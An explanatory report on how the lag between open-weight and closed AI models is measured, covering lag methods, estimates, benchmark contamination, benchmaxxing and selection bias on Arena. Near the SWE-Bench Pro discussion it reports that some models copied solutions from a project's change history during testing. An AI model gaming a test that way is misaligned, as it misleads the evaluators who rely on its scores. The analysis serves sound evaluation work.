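The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first reached the level the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the level the leader has now. If L(t) and F(t) are the best scores of the leader and the follower at date t, and T is today, then the backward-looking lag b and the forward-looking lag f satisfy

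L(T − b) = F(T)

F(T + f) = L(T)

Nearly all published estimates are backward-looking, because the forward-looking lag depends on models that don't exist yet.

The backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the leader's past pace. The forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's future pace. Suppose that the gap is 12 points and the leader has been gaining 2 points a month (the numbers are invented):

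| Follower's future pace | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 points a month | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 points a month | 6 months | 4 months |

The follower will reach the leader's current score sooner than the backward-looking lag suggests if progress speeds up for everyone, and later if it slows down.

When the pace of progress changes, the number of points that corresponds to a month of lag changes too. The top ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a four-month lag corresponded to about 5 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 161 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe the November score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Refitting the index may account for a couple of those 13 points,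 but at roughly that pace, a four-month lag corresponds to about 10 points. Open-weight models could therefore stay four months behind while their capability gap doubled.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research, and by January 2027 they triple the pace at which it improves its algorithms. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest. If the contribution from computing power stayed the same, overall progress would double, and a six-month lead would contain a year of progress at the old pace. A rival without such models would then need about a year to catch up. But in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model in under two hours, so the rival closes most of the gap without doing the research. Neither outcome follows from a six-month lag measured from past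 progress.

### Matching a model to an earlier one with the same score

The simplest method is to take the follower's best model and look up when the leader first had one at least as good. Raschka did this with the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, when it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed.

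The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, which shortens it. A release by the leader widens the gap in points but doesn't change the lag. When Fable 5.2 came out in November with 368 points, it put the closed frontier 31 points above Kimi, but the date on which closed models had first reached Kimi's score of 337 stayed the same.

The lag is shortest on release day and grows until the next release. Raschka gives release-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. If open-weight developers released a new leading model every 90 days, each 64 days behind at launch, the lag would climb from 64 to 154 days between releases and average 109. The average over all days measures the typical lag, but the release-day figure may be more useful for judging how quickly developers can copy an advance.

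Almost all of Ergo's lag existed when Amazon released it on 1 December. It scored 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, on 9 June. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 177 days.

The start date also depends on what is being compared. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, before anyone could download it. In a comparison of Chinese and American models, Kimi counts from the day people could use it, even if they couldn't download it yet, and by 27 October it was only 56 days behind Fable 5.1.

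When the leader rarely releases models, the follower's score often falls between those of two releases, and the lag depends on which one is used. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, has 151.6 points on its release on 20 April. The best closed model's score had risen from 150.0 (GPT-5, on 7 August 2025) to 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November). K2.6 was therefore 256 days behind the frontier model it had passed and 153 days behind the first one to reach its score. Raschka's rule uses the later date, which gives the shorter lag. This uncertainty has shrunk as releases have become more frequent. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the leading companies released a frontier model every 213 days on average in the period up to 2024, every 120 days in the next period and every 51 days since late 2025.

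The treatment of near-ties matters at least as much. The closed frontier stayed within 2.6 points of K2.6's score until 5 February 2026. If a difference that small counts as a tie, K2.6 was only about 75 days behind on its release day.

Epoch AI's four-month estimate includes a rule for such ties. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. To test significance, they refitted the index to many random samples of their benchmark scores. The open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older frontier model if it beat that model in at least 5% of the refits.

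This rule is generous to the follower, since a model that scores higher in only one refit in 20 is probably the weaker one. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six months also fits the 8-point gap better, because the frontier gains 14 points a year and so takes almost seven months to gain 8. Four months is therefore best read as the shortest lag reasonably consistent with the data.

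### Timing when each side crosses a fixed level

Another method fixes a level of capability in advance and measures how long after the leader a follower reaches it. This gives the forward-looking lag for the model that set the level, which can be known only once the follower catches up. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024.

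For each of the three periods in their study, they timed how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model:

| Period | Closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 20 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
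| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 20 months run from November 2022, Epoch AI's date for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves in each period. That holds if the period of agents begins with Opus 4.5, which they say is the view of most experts. But GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and scored higher on their tests. The time to match it was only about 30% shorter than the catch-up time in the previous period.

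The measured catch-up time also depends on which score level is chosen within a period. GPT-3.5 Turbo went unmatched for 20 months, but in the same period DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o after about seven and a half months. In the reasoning period, the first version of DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scored 12.1 points below the frontier's starting level. If the researchers had chosen a level 12 or 13 points lower, the catch-up time for that period would have been about four months. Catch-up time halved twice across three periods, which is weak evidence for a law, particularly because the researchers chose the periods and the models after the fact.

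Infrequent releases also make this method coarse, because a follower can cross a level only on the day it releases a model. If a company just misses the level, the whole wait until its next release counts as lag.

In October 2025, Epoch AI used a version of this method to average the time between the closed and open-weight frontiers at every ECI level both had reached since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch AI rounded it to three months in its headline. The average gap in points was 7, with an interval from 0 to 14. Near-ties again counted as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as matching GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. The gap closed at one point, when Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

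An average of this kind leaves out every level the follower hasn't reached yet, so it misses the slowest catch-ups. In October 2025 the best open-weight model with an ECI score had about 140 points and GPT-5 had 150, so the average left out the ten points in between. In Epoch AI's later table, Kimi K2.6 is the first open-weight model above 150, more than eight months after GPT-5, though GLM-5.1 had come within a tenth of a point two weeks earlier. Missing scores biased the average in the other direction. Epoch AI noted that newer open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, didn't have enough results for an ECI score and were probably better than the ones it could include.

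### Comparing fitted trend lines

The third method draws a smooth line through each side's results and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. Mozilla applied it to METR's data on how long a task models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing, which is about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Mozilla found that this horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. It estimated the lag at 4.4 months.

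Over 4.4 months, closed models' horizons grow by a factor of 1.74, or 0.8 doublings. That is the distance between the two lines on a given day, and it converts into two different lags:

backward-looking: 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months

forward-looking: 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.1 months

The second figure holds only if open models keep up their faster pace. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by 0.075 doublings a month and vanish in about 11 months. Small errors in the slopes greatly change that date. If open models' horizons doubled every 5 months instead of every 3.9, the gap would take almost four years to close, although the backward-looking lag would still be 4.4 months.

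Fitted lines work better than the other two methods when releases are rare. They have a value for every date, so the lag doesn't climb day by day and then drop. But they assume that progress is smooth. With few models on each side, one unusual release can tilt a line, and the fit spreads a sudden advance like o1-preview over the months before and after it. Cloutier and colleagues reject a single continuous trend for this reason. In their account, a closed lab makes an advance and jumps ahead, and then the others work out how it was done.

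### The main estimates

| Date | Source | What it compares | Method | Lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, general capability | Average over levels since 2023 | 3.5 months | 7 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, general capability | Equal score, average over days | 4 months | 8 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity | Equal score, on release | 4 to 7 months | |
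| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed, length of tasks | Fitted trends | 4.4 months | |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity | Equal score, on one day | 6 to 7 months | 11 |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Equal score, on one day | 93 days | 31 |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon's Ergo and closed models | Equal score, on one day | 177 days | 45 |

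The points in the last column are on different scales: the ECI in the first two rows, its cybersecurity version in the October 2026 row, and the Progress Index in Raschka's row.

Epoch AI describes the four-month gap as slightly larger than its earlier estimate of three months, but the difference is poor evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Four months is well inside the interval for the first estimate, and Epoch AI switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days between the two estimates. Both figures may also be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't release all their best models.

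AISI found in July that open-weight models lagged closed ones in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Three months later, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag near the top of AISI's new range. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). Closed models had by then reached 171.

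Much of the difference arises because AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI counted up to October. GLM-5.3 was already out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it, so at least eight weeks of the lag Epoch AI counted had built up after its release. By AISI's method, it was at most four to five months behind. The tests also differ, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests.

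The lag also depends on which ability is tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, a skill that has little to do with hacking or long programming tasks.

### A trend line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

In June 2026, a chart circulating online showed open-weight models closing in on closed ones. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), the founder of the AI company Doubleword, tested how far the chart could be trusted. Dborin used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to calculate how long ago closed models had been at the level of the best open-weight model. That lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it, when extended, reached zero around 3 December 2026.

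Raschka published his measurements on that day, and the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. This isn't an exact test of the prediction, because Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin the Intelligence Index. But in the late October version of the Intelligence Index, the best model with downloadable weights was 26 points behind the leader, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a week later, was 12 points behind. A gap of zero five weeks after that is very unlikely.

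Dborin didn't believe the line either, and the title is a joke. He repeated the calculation for 18 different Artificial Analysis measures and averaged the lags. The line through that average was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. It was a little under two months off Raschka's figure, compared with three months for the line that reached zero. This modestly favors the flat line, but the comparison covers only one day and uses a different index.

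His breakdown explains the failure better than the size of the miss does. Much of the improvement came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. Coding had so little lag left that it couldn't keep reducing the overall lag at the old rate. Extending the trend to zero therefore meant assuming that the lags in other abilities would soon start to fall as coding's had, when most of them were growing.

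The flat average has its own weakness for anyone writing a timeline, because it hides the difference between a lag of a month or two in one area and a lag of five months in another. In *AI 2027*, the leader pulls ahead because its models write code and help with AI research. For a scenario like that, the coding lag is closer to what the writer needs than the average is.

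## Checking for leaked questions and training towards the test

A gap in points or months can mislead if one of the models was trained on the test questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared four Chinese base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average, 85.2%. It could also reproduce 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and their reference solutions word for word, though its prompts didn't contain them. When the researchers gave no credit for questions a model could recite, ERNIE's average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four.

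### Three ways of training towards a test

Having test questions in the training data is an error, even by accident. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, which often includes copies of public benchmarks. Questions can also get into the smaller datasets that developers choose for later training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the training data for Olmo 3, which its developers publish. One dataset contained at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the mistake. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't run this kind of search.

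Companies routinely train models on tasks that resemble the test. A company that wants a model to work well on a command line will train it on many command-line tasks, and some will look like those in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a typical precaution, which was to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks and look for overlap.

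The practice becomes a problem when developers imitate a benchmark so closely that the score rises much more than the ability it is supposed to measure. People in the field call this benchmaxxing. The score is then a poor guide to how the model handles other tasks. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues point out in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* that the usual filters miss benchmaxxing because they look for copies and near-copies of test questions.

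Leaked questions and training towards the test are hard to separate, because a training task can be worded differently from a test question and still have the same solution. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such task in Olmo 3's training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of their problems from the competition site CodeForces. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since MBPP includes routine programming tasks such as flattening a nested list.

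Developers also train many versions of a model and keep the best. That is fine if they choose the version with one set of questions and report its score on another. If they use the same questions for both, the chosen version's score is partly luck. Suppose a company has ten equally good versions, each with a true score of 70%, and tests them on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. If the correlation between the versions' results is 0.5, the best will score about 73.5% on average, even though none was trained on the questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) counts repeated testing on the same held-out questions as a route to contamination.

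### What leakage does to a gap

Suppose that a model has memorised a share c of a benchmark's questions, and that it would get a share p right if it had seen none of them. It answers all the memorised questions correctly and a share p of the rest, so

score = c + (1 − c)p

Here is what this does to a leader with a true score of 70% and a follower with a true score of 60%:

| Memorised by the leader | Memorised by the follower | Leader's score | Follower's score | Leader's advantage in points |
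|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 30% | 30% | 79% | 72% | 7 |
| 0% | 20% | 70% | 68% | 2 |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 72% | −2 |
| 20% | 0% | 76% | 60% | 16 |

If both models have memorised the same share c of the questions, the gap between their scores shrinks to 1 − c times its original size. If the shares differ, the gap can shrink, widen or reverse. When only the follower has memorised questions, its score rises by c(1 − p), where p is its score without leakage, and in this example it overtakes the leader once c is above 25%.

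Leakage raises scores most on hard benchmarks, where a model would otherwise get more questions wrong. Memorising the answers to 20% of the questions adds 18 points to a true score of 10% but only 2 points to a true score of 90%. A sudden jump on a hard public benchmark is therefore a good reason to check for leaks.

If c is known, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true score, p = (score − c) / (1 − c). Qin and colleagues used a harsher adjustment. They marked every recited question wrong, which gives (1 − c)p, so a model with a true score of 70% that had memorised 30% of the questions would score 49%.

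Their adjusted figures are best read as lower limits, because ERNIE might have solved some of the recited questions without having memorised them. Among the questions it did not recite, it answered all six from HumanEval correctly, along with about 97% of those from the science benchmark OpenBookQA and about 86% of those from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. It may have memorised some of these too, since a model can fail to recite a question that was in its training data. But if ERNIE could have solved half of the recited questions unaided, its average would be about 77%, roughly level with DeepSeek's base model. The leak is therefore good reason to throw out ERNIE's first place, but much weaker evidence that ERNIE is the worst of the four.

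### The gap on public and private benchmarks

The owners of a private benchmark don't publish its questions, so developers can't easily train on them. If leaked questions and training towards the test help open-weight models more than closed ones, open-weight models should be further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones.

In 2026, the team that runs WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. They timed how long open-weight models took to cross score thresholds that closed models had already crossed. From about 110 crossings, they estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. They suspect that developers of open-weight models filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly,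 train more towards the public tests, or both.

Several things could make the private gap look too large:

- People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service. They use other hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and these sometimes run the model slightly worse because of bugs.
- Some private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to problems in FrontierMath, and the ARC-AGI questions pass through the services of the closed developers whenever someone tests their models. Any resulting leak would help closed models cross a threshold earlier.
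- The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed side more chances to be lucky. This affects public benchmarks too, so it explains less of the difference.

The public and private benchmarks also test different abilities. All three benchmarks that the team classed as reasoning tests were private, and open-weight models may simply be worse at reasoning. Many of the public benchmark scores also came from the developers themselves. The extra four months or so is therefore probably an overestimate of what leakage and benchmaxxing contribute.

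Splitting a single benchmark into public and private halves avoids the difference in subject. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 tasks in each half. Most models scored higher on the public half, by an average of 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open models. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 points lower on the public half. If these differences came from leakage, closed models benefited more than open ones, which is the opposite of what the WeirdML team suspects. But the comparison covers few models, and one half may suit some companies' models better, so *MCP-Atlas* treats the differences as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination.

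### Whether overfitting explains the Chinese scores

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, disagrees with people who conclude from results like these that Chinese models are close to the frontier only because their developers train towards the tests. He calls that explanation "incredibly naive and incorrect". He does assume that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to be seen as close behind. But he says they can also keep up legitimately by buying training environments, in which a model practises tasks and gets automatic feedback. American companies pay enormous sums for these environments, and Chinese companies buy the same ones later at a steep discount.

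His other argument is that Chinese open-weight models do unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks, which few developers would bother to target. The exceptions he names are WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, on which open-weight models are very far behind. He also finds them less reliable in use, for example when a task involves a lot of text. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, likewise describes closed models as more robust than open ones with similar scores.

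A government test in December 2026 supports Lambert. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports how well models attacked three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. Training on copies of old tests is unlikely to produce that result on new networks. The four-month gap between the releases is at the low end of AISI's July estimate of the open-weight lag in cybersecurity, and much shorter than the 8 to 10 months on the WeirdML team's private benchmarks. The result covers only one model and one field, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Chinese scores are mostly an illusion.

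### How to detect leakage

One method is to rewrite familiar questions and see whether scores fall. Qin and colleagues did this with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be unrelated to training, because the changes may have made the tasks harder. Qin and colleagues had no baseline from a model that had never seen the originals. Kimi led by 8 points on the original tasks and 5.5 on the changed ones, and this is more useful than the drop in scores for judging which model leads. With only 89 tasks, the difference between those two leads could easily be luck.

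Another method is to use questions newer than the model. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to guess missing parts of benchmark questions. All three guessed right much less often on newly generated questions than on those from existing benchmarks. This suggests that closed American models have also seen some of the older questions.

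New benchmark questions don't stay new for long. DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch because, as VentureBeat reported, the solutions to tasks taken from public code repositories are often in the training data. Within months of DeepSWE's release, researchers were rewriting its tasks to check for overfitting.

A new question can be compromised if it is based on older published material. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private medical benchmark based on published case reports. A model trained on the reports can recall the diagnosis without having seen the question before. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, and neither does searching the training data for matching text.

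A third method compares scores on a benchmark's public questions with scores on its held-out questions. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, has both sets. Across 47 combinations of models and settings, the ability estimates from the two sets had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public questions. This supports *GIM*'s ranking, because a leak of its public questions to one company would probably have shown up in the comparison.

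However, Spiesberger and colleagues found that a held-out set can miss a serious problem. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the one the model hadn't seen, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Even when reworded questions made up only about 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 or 11 points.

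Scores barely changed on a related benchmark of detective stories, so Olmo 3 seems to have learned how to do MuSR without becoming much better at reasoning. However, Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related benchmark, which may have been too hard to show an improvement. The contamination formula would understate the effect of learning how to do a benchmark, because it assumes that a leaked question helps a model answer only that question.

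Researchers can also look for signs of memorization in what a model writes. Terminal-Bench checks results with hidden tests, and a model shouldn't know any requirements that are missing from its instructions. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, none of which are in the instructions. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

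Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first on only one test in the Artificial Analysis index, Terminal-Bench 4.0. If it had lacked information about the hidden rules and failed those 9 tasks, its score on that test would have been about 14 points lower, and it could well have lost first place. Because the test has a 10% weight, Kimi's index total would have fallen by about 1.4 points, much less than its 12-point gap to Claude Opus 5.5.

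### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that it passes automatic tests the model can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by removing faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and most leading developers used it to show how well their models could program.

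By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for dropping the benchmark: many of the remaining tasks were faulty, and models had seen some of the solutions.

OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. If none of the 82 could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only 3 points above the record at the time. A model could score higher if it had memorized the original fixes, which contain details missing from the task descriptions. Near the top of the ranking on a benchmark like this,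 a leak can therefore raise a model's score more than better programming can.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and named the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact task description for some tasks, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number to do so.

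OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can use the formula to correct the scores. If the three companies' models had memorised similar shares, the true gaps between them were larger than the published ones, but the order could be wrong if the shares differed. In either case, a lead of a few points on SWE-bench Verified is not usable evidence.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because no model could recite a complete fix from it. Less than five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), the company withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken ones. Those points don't necessarily reflect memorization, because some of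 the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

Models can also find the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's history of changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how to prevent this. Before each task, Epoch AI deletes all changes made after the bug report, and it cuts off internet access. Neither step removes what a model memorized in training. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and has estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks contain errors.

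Memorisation may also exaggerate an American lead. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with an average of a month or two across many other benchmarks. The paper mentions memorisation as a concern.

To check for this, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely each solution was to have come from memory. It then removed every problem that looked suspicious for any of the models and compared the models again. At its reference setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the problems, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the model's published test results, the lead remained at stricter settings too. A check like this is more useful than a general assurance that the training data is clean, because it estimates how much of the gap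 depends on the suspect questions. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve its doubts about contamination.

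## Checking what was selected: model versions, benchmarks and test settings

In early 2025, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions can publish only the best result, and it can select benchmarks and test settings in the same way. Comparing its scores with those of a company that had only one try is unfair, even if every published score is accurate and no test questions leaked.

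### Keeping the best of several versions

The count of Meta's versions comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena covering about two million votes and 243 models. To find unreleased models, the researchers collected about 5,800 random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. Google had ten private versions on Arena in those months, Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for image tasks, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena, so they have a stake in the argument, as Arena does.

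As on a fixed benchmark, testing several equally good versions inflates the best score. On Arena, each measured rating is the true rating plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of σ, the chance that all N errors are below a value x is Φ(x/σ)^N, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the largest error is then

bias = c × σ, where c = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

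and φ is the normal density. For a single version c is zero, and for two versions it is 1/√π, or 0.56. Here are the results for a standard error of 10 points, which an Arena rating has after roughly 1,200 votes:

| Equal versions tested | c | Average bias in points | Win rate it implies against an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 50.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 | 51.7% |
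| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 52.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 53.2% |

With ten versions the bias is about 15 points, as large as the gap between first and third place on the text leaderboard in mid-November 2026. Most of the bias comes from the first few versions, and going from ten to 50 adds only another 7 points.

The bias fades as people keep voting on the chosen version, because the new votes did not influence the developer's choice. If the developer chose after 1,200 votes and the version then receives 2,000 more, the old votes make up 37.5% of the total and the bias falls from 15.4 points to 5.8. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,375 votes by November 2026. Even if Anthropic had picked it from ten equally good versions after 1,200 votes each, only about 0.2 points of bias would remain. The problem therefore mainly affects new models, which are also the ones that get news coverage.

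Real versions are rarely equal, so part of the gain from choosing the one with the highest score is usually real. Suppose the true ratings of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The best measured rating will be about 34 points above the average version. About 28 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that version and would remain if it were measured again, while the other 7 or so are luck.

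Singh and colleagues tried both cases on the live site in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both former candidates for release. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

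LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly replies that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. The copies were 17 points apart, and the margin of error on that difference was about 30. But a developer who may keep the higher score and drop the lower one gains from ordinary noise, which is what the experiment was meant to show. The two larger models were 38 points apart, slightly more than their combined margin of about 34, so that difference was probably at least partly real.

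The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The first figure requires the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires about 27. LMArena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. The one real pair of candidates fits the smaller figure better, since two versions would differ by about 30 points on average with a standard deviation of 27, and by about 73 with a standard deviation of 65.

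LMArena calculates a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for 50 equal versions with 3,000 votes each, so the two estimates of the part due to luck differ little. LMArena sees nothing wrong with the part that isn't luck: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." That is reasonable if all the competitors can search in the same way. If one company picks the favourite of 27 versions and another submits its only model, the first can come out ahead even if its typical version is worse.

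The most heated part of the dispute is whether all developers had the same opportunity to test multiple versions privately. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena answers that it published its rules in March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, including image models. Both accounts can be largely true, because a rule that is open to everyone can still mostly help companies that know about it and have many versions to test.

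In the same reply, LMArena announced that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the chosen model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. This would help, but a developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the mark. If the versions were equally strong and each had 2,000 votes, the average bias from testing ten would be about 12 points at release. For a developer that tested 27, it would be about 16 points at release and still about 8 when the mark was removed.

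### Unequal access to votes, and the case of Llama 4

Developers with more versions on the site also get more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for any model from the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of them.

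In one of its corrections, LMArena says that open models account for 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, which Singh and colleagues count separately from open-weight ones. Their two categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number, so the two sources disagree less than the correction suggests.

To measure the effect of Arena data, the researchers trained versions of one model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions scored by an AI judge, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. This increase of 26.4 percentage points is the 112% relative gain reported in the paper's summary. The extra data did little to improve results on other tasks.

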